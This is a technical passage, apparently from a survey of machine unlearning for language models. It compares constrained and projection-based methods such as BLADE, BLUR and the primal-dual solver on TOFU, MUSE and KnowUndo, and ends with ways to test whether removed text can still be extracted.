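With ρ = 10, the three retain losses in the earlier trace give multipliers of 3.0, 3.5 and 3.45. The symmetric rule gave 3.0 for the last one. After one violation, λ therefore stays high for a long time, which should prevent the cycle in which λ falls, the retain loss climbs back over the ceiling and λ has to rise again. The rule as printed allows λ to become negative, which would reward a higher retain loss, so an implementation needs a floor at zero.

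Repair goes in the inner loop because that loop takes several unconstrained steps for every outer step. If forgetting were there instead, the model would take several destructive steps before anything counteracted them. Each round ends with a forget step, so it is sensible to run a last round of repair before the final check.

BLADE leaves the original weights frozen and trains low-rank adapters (LoRA). For a weight matrix W₀, training adds the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one:

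$$W'=W_0+sBA$$

with s a fixed scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a pair of factors of rank 16 has 131,072. For the whole of Llama 2 7B this comes to about 40 million trainable weights, or 0.6% of the model (Toufikuzzaman and colleagues put it at roughly 0.2%). The adapters limit what an update can change, and removing them restores the original model. That is convenient for undoing a mistake, but a provider who distributes the model must merge the adapters into the weights first, or anyone can take them off and get the text back.

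### Which parts of the solver matter

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed BLADE's parts one at a time in tests on MUSE Books. The combined score is the same harmonic mean as in the earlier comparison of forget terms.

| Version | Forget-set knowledge | Verbatim memorisation | Retained knowledge | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLADE | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| No repair steps | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.631 | 0.819 |
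| Forgetting in the inner loop | 0.372 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.506 |
| All weights trained, no adapters | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.306 | 0.459 |
| No multiplier or penalty | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.233 |

These are single runs, but most of the gaps are far larger than the full method's standard deviation of 0.01 over five seeds. The multiplier and penalty matter most. When the two loops swapped roles, λ grew without bound and forgetting stalled, so much of the forbidden text stayed memorised.

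The repair steps made almost no difference here, and the published settings suggest that they were too small. Repair uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0002. If the gradient is clipped to length 1 in these steps too, three of them move the weights by at most 0.0006 in total. The forget step uses Adam, which can move each of the 40 million weights by about 0.00003, for a total distance of about 0.19, some 300 times as far. Repair did help on the harder MUSE News task, where three steps worked better than none at each of the eight ceilings tested, and six steps brought no further gain.

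The result without adapters is harder to interpret because some of the damage may come from steps that were too large. That version presumably kept BLADE's learning rate of 0.00003, which is three times the rate the same paper uses for gradient difference and the primal-dual solver, which both train all the weights.

There is also little evidence that lowering λ slowly helps. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues varied the decay factor from 0.01 to 1 (the symmetric rule). Over that range, the combined score varied by 0.063 on the privacy part of KnowUndo and by no more than 0.07 on MUSE Books. The asymmetry may make training smoother without improving the final model much.

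The two stress tests were run on MUSE News. One used a forget set four times as large, and the other made four removal requests in sequence, which Entesari and colleagues had left for future work. BLADE's combined score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 in both tests. The primal-dual solver scored 0.005 on the larger forget set, and in the sequential test its score fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two requests.

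This large difference matters in practice because a provider will rarely get only one removal request. But it may not come from BLADE's way of updating λ, since the primal-dual runs also trained all the weights and used logit-margin flattening, and either change alone made BLADE perform much worse in the ablations. Nobody has run the primal-dual solver with adapters and clamped entropy on the same test, and the test included no other methods.

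### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Gradient projection changes the direction of one of the gradients, whereas the solvers so far change how much weight each gradient gets. If the gradient of the forget term, g_F, and the gradient of the retain loss, g_R, point partly against each other, the solver can remove the conflicting part from either.

**BLUR**, the method of Reisizadeh and colleagues, favours forgetting. It removes from the retain gradient its component along the forget gradient, and moves the weights against

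$$u=\gamma g_F+g_R-\frac{g_F\cdot g_R}{\lVert g_F\rVert^2}\,g_F$$

with γ a positive constant. To first order, every update lowers the forget term by γ‖g_F‖² times the step size, whatever the retain gradient looks like. On MUSE News, verbatim memorisation fell to zero early in training and retained knowledge then gradually recovered. The formula removes the shared component even when the two gradients agree, which throws away some useful progress.

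Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the forget gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. The proof assumes that both losses are bounded, so it does not cover gradient ascent. The result concerns only how close training gets to a stationary point and does not bound the retain loss.

**Geometric disentanglement** instead protects performance on the retained data. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect the gradients of a small batch of retained texts and remove the part of the forget gradient that lies in their span. The remainder is perpendicular to each of those gradients, so to first order, a step along it leaves the loss on each of those texts unchanged. The update then adds the ordinary retain gradient.

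A small example with a single retained gradient shows how much the two methods differ. Let g_F = (1, 0), g_R = (−0.6, 0.8) and γ = 1.

| Update | Direction u | Fall in forget term per unit step | Fall in retain loss per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| BLUR | (1.0, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Geometric disentanglement | (0.04, 1.28) | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| The same, forget part only | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |

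Zhou and colleagues point out that the projected forget gradient still lowers the forget term unless the original gradient lies entirely in the retained span. This is true of the projected gradient alone, but adding the retain gradient can cancel the decrease, as it nearly does here. If the forget and retain gradients have equal length, the full update makes the model forget less whenever the cosine between them is below about −0.62.

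One of their own results looks like this trade. When they applied the projection to a reweighted form of gradient ascent used to remove knowledge of cyberattacks, MMLU accuracy rose from 25.5%, about chance, to 55.0%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, from 24.6% to 38.2%. With other forget terms, the projection often improved both forgetting and retention.

The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's update separately, which can undo the projection. Suppose the gradient of the retain loss is (1, 1) and the projected update is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. If Adam shrinks the second component tenfold, the update becomes (1, −0.1), which is no longer perpendicular and again changes the retain loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore define "perpendicular" using the optimiser's scaling.

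**A first-order projection protects retained data only when steps are small.** It ignores the curvature of the retain loss, and Zhou and colleagues show that the remaining drift in that loss can grow with the square of the step size. In the earlier example with two weights, the retain loss had curvature 100 in the first weight and 1 in the second, and the forget gradient was (10, 2). The original model was at the minimum of the retain loss, so its retain gradient is zero and the projection leaves the forget gradient unchanged. A step of 0.01 times the forget gradient raises the retain loss by 0.5 nats, five times a tolerance of 0.1.

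A step a tenth as long raises the retain loss by only 0.005 nats. After that step the retain gradient is about (1, 0.002), and the next projection removes nearly all further movement in the first weight. With small steps, the method can therefore respond while the damage is still small. Step size matters in practice because Zhou and colleagues build their span from the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the original model, and the gradient of that divergence is exactly zero at the start.

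Projection also corrects each update without accounting for earlier errors, so small errors can add up over thousands of updates. Texts outside the sampled batch get only partial protection. On MUSE Books, gradient difference left the model with a retained-knowledge score of zero, and adding the projection did not raise it. Someone who needs a firm limit on the retain loss should still measure it, and can use a multiplier and a projection together.

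### Failures and their signs

A log of λ, the forget term and the held-out retain loss reveals most problems early.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The retain loss swings above and below the ceiling, and λ follows with a delay | Dual step too large | A smaller dual step, or a quadratic penalty |
| λ grows without end and the retain loss stays above the ceiling | Ceiling too tight, or a model already too damaged to recover | An earlier checkpoint with a higher tolerance or a weaker forget term |
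| λ stays at zero | Ceiling too loose, or a forget term that has reached its end point | Check the forget threshold, then tighten the ceiling if there is damage |
| λ jumps about while the held-out loss is steady | Noisy batches | Larger batches, or a smaller dual step |
| The retain loss leaps after one update | Weight step or penalty too large | An earlier checkpoint with a smaller weight step or ρ |

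The primal-dual runs of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues **oscillated** on every benchmark. They used a dual step of 5 on TOFU and 1 on MUSE, compared with 0.1 for BLADE. BLADE's runs went through three phases. First, the forget term fell while the retain loss stayed within the ceiling. Then the retain loss spiked briefly, which raised λ. After that, both losses declined smoothly. A single spike therefore doesn't indicate a problem if λ rises and the retain loss comes back down.

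If the multiplier λ keeps growing, the ceiling on retained-data loss may be below the original model's loss. λ then starts to rise at the first update, before forgetting has done any damage. Measuring the original model's loss again on the same data and comparing it with the ceiling helps check for this.

A multiplier λ of zero does no harm if every passage already meets its forget threshold, but it may rise too slowly if damage appears later. With a dual step of 0.1 and a constant violation of 0.2 nats, λ needs 100 updates to rise from 0 to 2.

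Noise in the measured loss affects the two multiplier rules differently. With batches of 32 texts and the spread assumed earlier, the measured loss has a standard error of about 0.09 nats. At a dual step of 10, λ then moves by around 0.9 per update even if the true loss is exactly at the ceiling. Under the symmetric rule, these moves cancel on average. Under BLADE's rule, upward moves count ten times as much as downward ones, so λ keeps rising until the true loss is about 0.08 nats below the ceiling, which wastes most of a tolerance of 0.1.

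The text-by-text comparison suggested for the final check also works during training. If λ is updated using the average change in loss from the original model's stored values, the standard error for a batch of 32 falls from 0.09 to 0.018 nats, under the same assumptions as before.

Too strong a penalty can also ruin a run. BLADE's utility on MUSE Books collapsed at ρ = 0.5. The sweep went up to 2, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mention no collapse at higher values, so this may have been one unlucky run.

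### Time and memory

Updating a multiplier costs almost nothing, because it is one number and the retain loss is already available. The extra cost comes from additional gradients, additional training steps and stored copies of the model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured these on a single H100, a data-centre GPU:

| Method | TOFU 10%, 1B model | MUSE Books, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 min, 18.4 GB | 22 min, 79.2 GB |
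| Gradient difference | 2.2 min, 23.6 GB | 43 min, 39.5 GB |
| Negative preference optimisation | 5.9 min, 29.2 GB | 94 min, 79.2 GB |
| Primal-dual | 2.0 min, 20.9 GB | 75 min, 39.5 GB |
| BLUR with the preference loss | 6.0 min, 36.5 GB | 96 min, 79.2 GB |
| BLADE | 12.8 min, 12.2 GB | 112 min, 19.3 GB |

BLADE was the slowest method but needed the least memory. The 16-bit weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 13.5 GB. Training all of them with Adam at the same precision adds about 40 GB for gradients and optimiser statistics, while the adapters add about 0.24 GB. The other memory figures for the 7B model are not a fair comparison. Gradient ascent apparently needed twice as much memory as gradient difference, even though gradient difference does strictly more computation, so the training settings must have differed.

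SAUL took 267 seconds on the 10% TOFU task with a three-billion-parameter model, and 221 seconds without the forget-side shift. A baseline with separate AdamW statistics but neither SAM nor a multiplier took 164 seconds. Peak memory was 84.4 GB for SAUL and 79.9 GB for the baseline.

Zhou and colleagues report that their projection adds less than 3% to training time and less than 5% to memory. They limit the overhead by using a small retained batch and projecting only selected weight matrices. A single full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes another 13.5 GB, so applying the projection to every weight with many retained texts would need far more memory.

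## What the measured comparisons show

An unlearning run has two results, how much of the forbidden text the model forgot and how much performance it lost on retained data. One method can look better than another only because its run stopped at a different point. Some studies combine both results into one score. Others compare methods at equal forgetting or equal performance loss, which is more informative but needs more tuning.

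### TOFU across model sizes

Entesari and colleagues removed 10% of the TOFU authors from four models with one to eight billion parameters. They compared their primal-dual solver, which flattens logits under a retain ceiling, with five methods that have no ceiling: gradient difference, negative preference optimisation (NPO), SimNPO, DPO and RMU. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer and is the closest of the five to relabelling. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random target. All five used a trade-off weight of 1.

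Each cell of the table lists model utility first and forget success second. Forget success is the harmonic mean of the truth ratio on the forget set, one minus the answer probability, and one minus the ROUGE score.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.595 / 0.194 | 0.660 / 0.083 | 0.628 / 0.013 | 0.638 / 0.034 |
| Retrained | 0.590 / 0.691 | 0.645 / 0.694 | 0.649 / 0.693 | 0.642 / 0.670 |
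| Gradient difference | 0.434 / 0.616 | 0.529 / 0.583 | 0.626 / 0 | 0.461 / 0 |
| DPO | 0.561 / 0.603 | 0.609 / 0.540 | 0.497 / 0.596 | 0.488 / 0.591 |
| NPO | 0.475 / 0.672 | 0.514 / 0.676 | 0.652 / 0.739 | 0.543 / 0.744 |
| SimNPO | 0.596 / 0.248 | 0.653 / 0.196 | 0.603 / 0.481 | 0.547 / 0.493 |
| RMU | 0.570 / 0.689 | 0.644 / 0.561 | 0.657 / 0.900 | 0.633 / 0.630 |
| Primal-dual | 0.602 / 0.740 | 0.680 / 0.914 | 0.725 / 0.960 | 0.602 / 0.933 |

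The primal-dual solver forgot the most on every model and had the highest utility on the three Llama models. But a retrained model, which is the reference, scores only about 0.69 for forgetting, so the solver's 0.96 far overshoots it. On the smallest model, RMU comes closest to the retrained model, with both of its scores within 0.02 of the reference. A language-model judge ranked retention differently, with SimNPO first on the two smaller models, RMU first on the two larger ones, and the primal-dual solver second on all four.

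Gradient difference scores zero on the two largest models because they produced no text in reply to forget questions, which makes the truth ratio zero and therefore the harmonic mean zero. The judge gave one of these two, a Llama model, the maximum score of 10 for forgetting.

DPO did worse on larger Llama models. On the 8B model, the judge's retention score fell from 9.6 to 5.3 and its relevance score from 9.9 to 6.2. Refusals may have spread to questions the model should still answer. No study here tests plain relabelling on TOFU, so the DPO results give only a rough idea of how it would perform.

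The weight of 1 is the main weakness of this comparison. On the 1B model, SimNPO caused hardly any forgetting, while gradient difference reduced the model's utility by 27%. The same weight was apparently too heavy for one method and too light for the other, although their learning rates may also have contributed. The table therefore doesn't show how well a tuned weighted sum would do. Entesari and colleagues say they couldn't do much tuning, which may have held back their own method as well.

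### The same benchmark with five seeds

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran the 1B model on all three TOFU forget sets, with five random seeds for each method. Their score is the harmonic mean of model utility, one minus the answer probability, and one minus ROUGE.

Plain gradient ascent preserved utility when the forget set was 1% of the data, scoring 0.596 against 0.597 for the retrained model. Utility fell to 0.008 at 5% and to zero at 10%. The number of updates probably explains much of the difference. Ten passes in batches of 32 come to roughly 13 updates for 40 questions (1%), 63 for 200 (5%) and 125 for 400 (10%). The 1% run therefore used about as many updates as Jang and colleagues did, while the others ran five to ten times as long. Forgetting was also incomplete at 1%, since the forgotten answers still had an average probability of 0.48, compared with 0.17 after retraining. The 3B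 model kept a utility of 0.481 at 5% but also collapsed at 10%.

Methods with a retain ceiling scored much higher than those without one. The primal-dual solver scored 0.690, 0.740 and 0.797 on the three forget sets, and BLADE scored about 0.80 on all of them. The best method without a ceiling scored 0.576, 0.614 and 0.691. The primal-dual scores are good evidence for the approach because they come from a competing group that had no reason to inflate them.

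BLADE's lead over the primal-dual solver is less meaningful. At 1%, their utilities were 0.599 and 0.602, so the whole lead comes from forgetting. BLADE cut the probability of the forbidden answers to 0.002, while the primal-dual solver cut it to 0.186, much closer to the retrained model's 0.166. The score keeps rising as this probability falls, so the retrained model gets only 0.655. On the 3B model at 10%, the primal-dual solver scored higher, 0.857 to 0.836, but a language-model judge rated BLADE higher, 0.965 to 0.940.

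A single run can also be misleading because results vary between seeds. BLUR with the preference loss had an average utility of 0.089 at 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so some runs must have kept far more utility than others.

### MUSE Books and News

MUSE is more informative than TOFU about memorised text because its verbatim score requires a model to continue a long passage, which is much closer to what a novelist or publisher complains about. None of TOFU's scores requires a long continuation.

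Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured these averages over five seeds on Llama 2 7B. "Verbatim" and "knowledge" refer to the forget set, and "retained" refers to knowledge of the retain set.

| | Books, verbatim | Books, knowledge | Books, retained | News, verbatim | News, knowledge | News, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.145 | 0.303 | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.324 | 0.552 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
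| Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.043 | 0.329 | 0.269 |
| NPO | 0.342 | 0.303 | 0.574 | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.435 |
| SimNPO | 0.002 | 0.238 | 0.600 | 0.542 | 0.628 | 0.513 |
| RMU | 0.113 | 0.210 | 0.598 | 0.267 | 0.495 | 0.434 |
| BLUR with the preference loss | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.146 | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| Primal-dual | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.372 | 0.092 | 0.525 | 0.508 |
| BLADE | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.638 | 0.211 | 0.545 | 0.490 |

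On Books, BLADE removed the most text with the least damage. SimNPO, which has no constraint, came close, with practically no verbatim memorisation and 0.600 of retained knowledge. RMU's forgetting was closest to the retrained model's. The primal-dual solver kept only 0.372 of retained knowledge, well below four methods that have no ceiling.

On News, where the forget and retain texts are most alike, the primal-dual solver had the highest combined score, 0.033 above BLADE's. About half of that lead comes from pushing verbatim overlap below the retrained model's level of 0.204. If both methods had matched that level exactly, the lead would be about 0.017. Neither method removed much knowledge of the articles, and the primal-dual solver's advantage disappeared in the stress tests described earlier.

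The solver's fixed ceiling of 1.5 nats on retain loss may explain why it damaged the model on the easier task but led on the harder one. The original Books model reproduces its novels almost perfectly, so it had probably fitted its retain set closely and started with a low retain loss. A ceiling of 1.5 would then have allowed a lot of damage. If the News model started nearer to 1.5, the same ceiling would have been much tighter. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues don't give the starting losses, so this is a guess, but measuring the retain loss of each original model would settle it.

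The earlier News results from Entesari and colleagues show the opposite. In their 7B experiment, the primal-dual solver forgot the most but scored lowest of the five methods on retained knowledge, at 0.397. Gradient difference scored 0.482 there and 0.269 in the later experiment. On a 13B model, gradient difference beat the primal-dual solver at retention and, narrowly, at forgetting. A method's results are hard to predict without knowing the settings.

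SHRED is the nearest comparison for relabelling. On News, it removed about as much verbatim text as BLADE but scored lower on retained knowledge, 0.389 compared with 0.490. On Books, it scored 0.519 on retained knowledge, between the primal-dual solver and BLADE. Some of the difference may arise because SHRED has no retain set, rather than because it relabels text instead of using a constraint.

### When a combined score misleads

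The problem with combined scores is clearest in the copyright part of KnowUndo. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues scored each model by the harmonic mean of MMLU accuracy, ROUGE on retained questions and one minus ROUGE on forget questions. BLADE scored highest at 0.477, but the original model scored 0.456 without any unlearning. The primal-dual solver scored 0.442, lower than the original model, even though it cut ROUGE on the forget set from 0.244 to 0.011.

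This happened because the original model already scored 0.756 on the forgetting part but only 0.336 on retained ROUGE. A harmonic mean is most sensitive to its lowest scores, so the fall in retained ROUGE to 0.285 outweighed nearly complete forgetting. The privacy part separates the methods better. BLADE scored 0.605, the primal-dual solver 0.546, SimNPO 0.544 and the original model 0.450.

### Who tuned what

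The two groups' TOFU baselines are nearly the same runs, so their results don't independently confirm each other. On the 1B model at 10%, the two studies give utilities of 0.434 and 0.435 for gradient difference, 0.596 and 0.597 for SimNPO, and 0.570 and 0.572 for RMU. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used the default settings of OpenUnlearning, a shared toolkit, and Entesari and colleagues cite the same toolkit. The agreement shows that the code is reproducible, but not that the baselines were well tuned.

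SimNPO was probably the method most disadvantaged by its settings in the five-seed experiment. The answers it was meant to forget still had an average probability of about 0.85 on every TOFU forget set. It reached a forget quality of 0.99 in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, so it can forget with suitable settings.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tuned BLADE more than most of the baselines. They adjusted its learning rate and ceiling between benchmarks, and made 120 runs to test its sensitivity to five of its settings. They also set the primal-dual solver and BLUR separately for each benchmark, while most baselines kept the same settings on TOFU, MUSE and KnowUndo. This favours the methods that were tuned, though using default settings is a reasonable way to limit the work.

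### Equal forgetting

Choi and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by tuning every method they could to the same level of forgetting. On TOFU, they used a grid search to bring ROUGE on the forget set down to about 0.03, then compared the knowledge the models retained, using the same GPT-graded score as SAUL's ablation.

They also added the forget threshold and its multiplier to existing methods. This is the cleanest test of a constraint in any of these studies. The first baseline in the table keeps separate AdamW statistics for forgetting and retention. Sharp Min–Max makes the loss on retained data less sensitive to small weight changes and the forget loss more sensitive to them. Each cell gives the score without the constraint, then with it.

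| | 1B, 1% | 1B, 10% | 3B, 1% | 3B, 5% | 3B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AdamW statistics | 61.9 → 64.8 | 67.5 → 68.8 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 74.5 → 75.8 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
| Sharp Min–Max | 62.6 → 67.1 | 79.7 → 82.0 | 76.2 → 76.2 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 73.4 → 77.8 |
| SAUL | 57.3 → 72.8 | 68.7 → 76.9 | 79.2 → 82.2 | 81.5 → 81.9 | 75.6 → 83.9 |

The constraint raised the score by between 0 and 15.5 points, and by at most 4.5 points for the two existing methods. On the 3B model, the gain for those two methods grew with the size of the forget set, which makes sense if the constraint helps mainly by stopping training once the model has unlearned enough. On the 1B model with the 1% forget set, most of the benefit was on questions about real authors, which are related to the forget set but not part of it. With separate AdamW statistics, for example, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 54.4% on real authors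 and fell slightly on retained authors.

There are two reasons to discount these gains a little. The constrained versions had two extra settings to tune, the threshold and the multiplier's step size, and the matching was imperfect. In the 3B experiment at 10%, adding the constraint to the AdamW baseline raised the share of forget questions the model still answered correctly from 1.4% to 6.0%.

The underlying method can matter more than the constraint. On the 1B model at 10%, Sharp Min–Max scored 79.7 without a constraint, while SAUL scored 76.9 with one. The primal-dual solver scored 77.1 in the same setting, which differs from SAUL's score by less than the variation between runs. So a ceiling on retain loss and a threshold on forgetting did equally well there, even though the experiment was run by researchers who argue for the threshold.

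Choi and colleagues did not get every method to the forgetting target. On the 1B model at 1%, BLUR scored 71.4 with a forget ROUGE of 0.28, and they excluded it from the ranking because it forgot too little. The primal-dual solver scored 66.2 with a forget ROUGE of 0.17. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured a forget ROUGE of 0.41 on the same task for a model retrained without the forget data, so both methods were already below that baseline. Excluding BLUR is still defensible, because its model answered 36% of the forget questions correctly, compared with 8% for the primal-dual solver.

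Choi and colleagues used each of four methods to bring a model's accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, close to chance, then compared accuracy on MMLU. MMLU accuracy was 54.2% with SAUL, 54.0% with BLUR, 53.5% with Sharp Min–Max and 41.4% with a method designed to resist relearning. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the large gap to the constraint alone, since the methods differ in several other ways. BLUR also did almost as well as SAUL without a forget threshold, which supports their caution.

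The results on MUSE Books are similar. SAUL and BLUR scored 48.3 and 48.4 on retained knowledge, down from 66.9 before unlearning. SAUL forgot more of the novels than BLUR and left a smaller privacy leakage. But both methods lost more than a quarter of the retained knowledge, which would be unacceptable for many uses.

### Equal utility

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, instead compared methods under a floor on utility. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on UltraChat, a set of dialogues. For each method, they varied one setting, such as the learning rate of gradient ascent, and found the largest reduction in verbatim reproduction among the runs that kept at least 90% of the original utility. This procedure solves the constrained problem by trial and error.

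Gated subspace steering, proposed by the researchers who ran the comparison, corrects the model's activations during generation at positions where a detector responds strongly, and leaves the weights unchanged. The task vector method takes the change in weights produced by training on the texts and subtracts it from the model's weights. ROME edits individual facts.

| Largest reduction (%) | Llama, UltraChat | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, UltraChat | Qwen, GSM8K |
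|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 95.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 95.7 | 1.3 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| NPO | 88.8 | 2.2 | 71.5 | 6.9 |
| SimNPO | 95.5 | 2.2 | 78.8 | 7.2 |
| Task vector | 77.0 | 25.1 | 66.0 | 25.4 |
| ROME | 38.0 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 14.5 |
| Gated subspace steering | 48.0 | 33.5 | 51.4 | 35.2 |

Three further methods never exceeded 43%.

The results differ sharply between models and between kinds of text. On Llama's dialogues, plain gradient ascent with a suitable learning rate did as well as any other method. On Qwen's dialogues it was nearly useless, while DPO, NPO and SimNPO still removed most of the reproduction. On mathematics, no method removed as much as 36% of the reproduction, and the three preference losses removed at most 7%. A test on only one model's dialogues is therefore not enough to recommend gradient ascent or rule it out.

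The mathematics results may reflect a real conflict between removing memorised text and preserving utility, because the wording of a worked solution follows largely from the reasoning. A model that can no longer write the memorised solution may also be worse at solving similar problems. But the learning-rate search could also produce some of the low numbers. If one learning rate barely affects reproduction and the next one tried takes utility below 90%, the table shows almost no reduction, even if a rate between them would have worked. A solver that adjusts its multiplier during training is meant to find such intermediate points. The study didn't include one, so its results don't show whether a constraint would have helped.

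A loose limit on retain loss can give little protection, as the settings for NPO show. Training stopped early only if the retain loss rose above three times its starting value. In one test on a very small language model, perplexity started at 57.7, a loss of 4.06 nats. Three times that is 12.2 nats, which is worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. NPO removed all the measured reproduction in that test, but perplexity rose to 229.

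Zhang, Shang and Li also tested Pythia models on text from their original training data, which is closer to the real problem than text from recent fine-tuning. These models have 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and no model in the other comparisons here has more than 13 billion, so all of them are small by commercial standards. On the 6.9B model, steering cut the share of test passages that the model reproduced exactly from 89.3% to 7.0%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2, or 0.40 nats per token. A neuron-pruning method called Act cut the share to 30.3% with no rise in perplexity. Steering would be the better choice with a tolerance of 0.5 nats, but it would exceed a tolerance of 0.1, so Act would be better there.

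## Checking whether the text can still come out

Most benchmark scores are averages over many texts, based on one greedy output per prompt, but a provider responsible for a released model needs to know the worst case. The first checks take the least compute because they need only one pass of the model over each forbidden text.

### One text at a time

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) showed in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* that an average can hide failures. They used gradient ascent to remove 32 passages of 200 tokens from a GPT-Neo model. Like Jang and colleagues, they stopped when average memorisation accuracy (the share of tokens that the model ranks first) fell to the level of unseen text, 33%. At that point, five passages still scored above 60% and eight scored below 10%.

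Their remedy, selective gradient ascent, rescores every passage after each pass and applies ascent only to those above a limit, which they set at 70%. Once no passage exceeds the limit, training continues on the most memorised one until the average reaches the target. When they removed 32 passages from the 2.7-billion-parameter model, plain ascent left an average of 11.6 outside the 15% to 60% range, compared with 2.0 for the selective version. The selective version also had a slightly higher dialogue score, at 9.7 compared with 8.7. With 512 passages its advantage was smaller, with 6.6 outside the range compared with 9.4 for plain ascent.

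Bărbulescu and Triantafillou call a passage extractable if more than 60% of its tokens are the model's top choice. This overstates the risk that the model will produce the whole passage. At 60%, about 80 of the 200 tokens are not the top choice. Each of those has a probability of at most one half, so the whole passage has a probability of at most 0.5⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. The danger is a shorter stretch in which nearly every token is the model's top choice.

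A better test computes the generation probability of every 50-token window. A 200-token passage has about 150 windows, and a single pass gives the token probabilities for all of them. The test records the highest window probability in each text and counts the texts that exceed the threshold. It also detects when a model has lost only the opening token of a passage, because the later windows still have a high probability. A low result rules out exact recitation after the true preceding text, but it doesn't cover other prompts or rewordings.

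### Many tries at the same prompt

If one attempt produces the passage with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the probability that it generates the whole passage is about 0.005. A tester who samples one output would therefore miss the passage 99.5% of the time. The chance that 200 samples all miss it is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that it comes out at least once.

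Hayes and colleagues measured how much memorised text a single greedy output misses. On 10,000 Enron emails from the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, whereas repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For the 12B model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The extractions reflected memorisation rather than luck, since with 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails from outside the training data.

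The formula also turns a permitted leak rate r into a target for p:

$$p\le 1-(1-r)^{1/k}\approx \frac{r}{k}$$

For a permitted rate of 1%, the targets are:

| Attempts | Highest permitted p | Loss per token for 50 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.37 |

The 0.1% extraction cut-off used earlier is too lax if someone can make many attempts, since 1,000 attempts at that probability have a 63% chance of producing the text at least once. For a long passage, allowing for a thousand times as many attempts raises the required loss by only 0.14 nats per token. If the 1% limit applies to a whole forget set of 1,000 passages, dividing the target probability by 1,000 is enough, and this raises the required loss by the same amount.

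Hayes and colleagues don't recommend particular values, because a leaked phone number matters more than a leaked stock phrase. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker could make, and note that a provider can limit that number. The provider can't limit queries once the weights have been downloaded, so a model for public release needs a much lower p.

The tester must also compute p for the sampling settings that users can choose. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Suppose each token of the passage has probability 0.9 and its only alternative has 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, each token's probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988, and the passage's probability rises from 0.005 to 0.54. The tester can compute p at every temperature from one set of logits.

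### When many different answers would count as a leak

Multiplying token probabilities works for an exact string. A fact can come out in countless wordings, so the tester has to sample answers and judge them. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, define a score for this purpose, the expected highest leakage among k answers to the same prompt. If answers either leak or don't, and c of n sampled answers leak, their estimate is

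$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that k answers drawn from the n include at least one leak. They sampled 200 answers per prompt and estimated the score for k up to 128. On TOFU they removed 10% of the authors from Llama 3.2 1B, and a second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. These are the scores at a temperature of 1:

| | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
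|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR with the preference loss | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

LoUK, which trains few parameters, leaks less than half as often as BLUR on the first answer but more often than BLUR across 128 answers. The same paper proposes RULE, which samples answers during training and adds the ones that leak to the forget set.

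The retrained model was not trained on these authors, yet it scores 0.622 over 128 answers because some answers are easy to guess. Only a score above the retrained model's is therefore evidence of memory. By this measure, gradient difference and the preference loss leak, while BLUR and LoUK don't. RULE scores far below the retrained model, which suggests that it also suppresses ordinary guesses.

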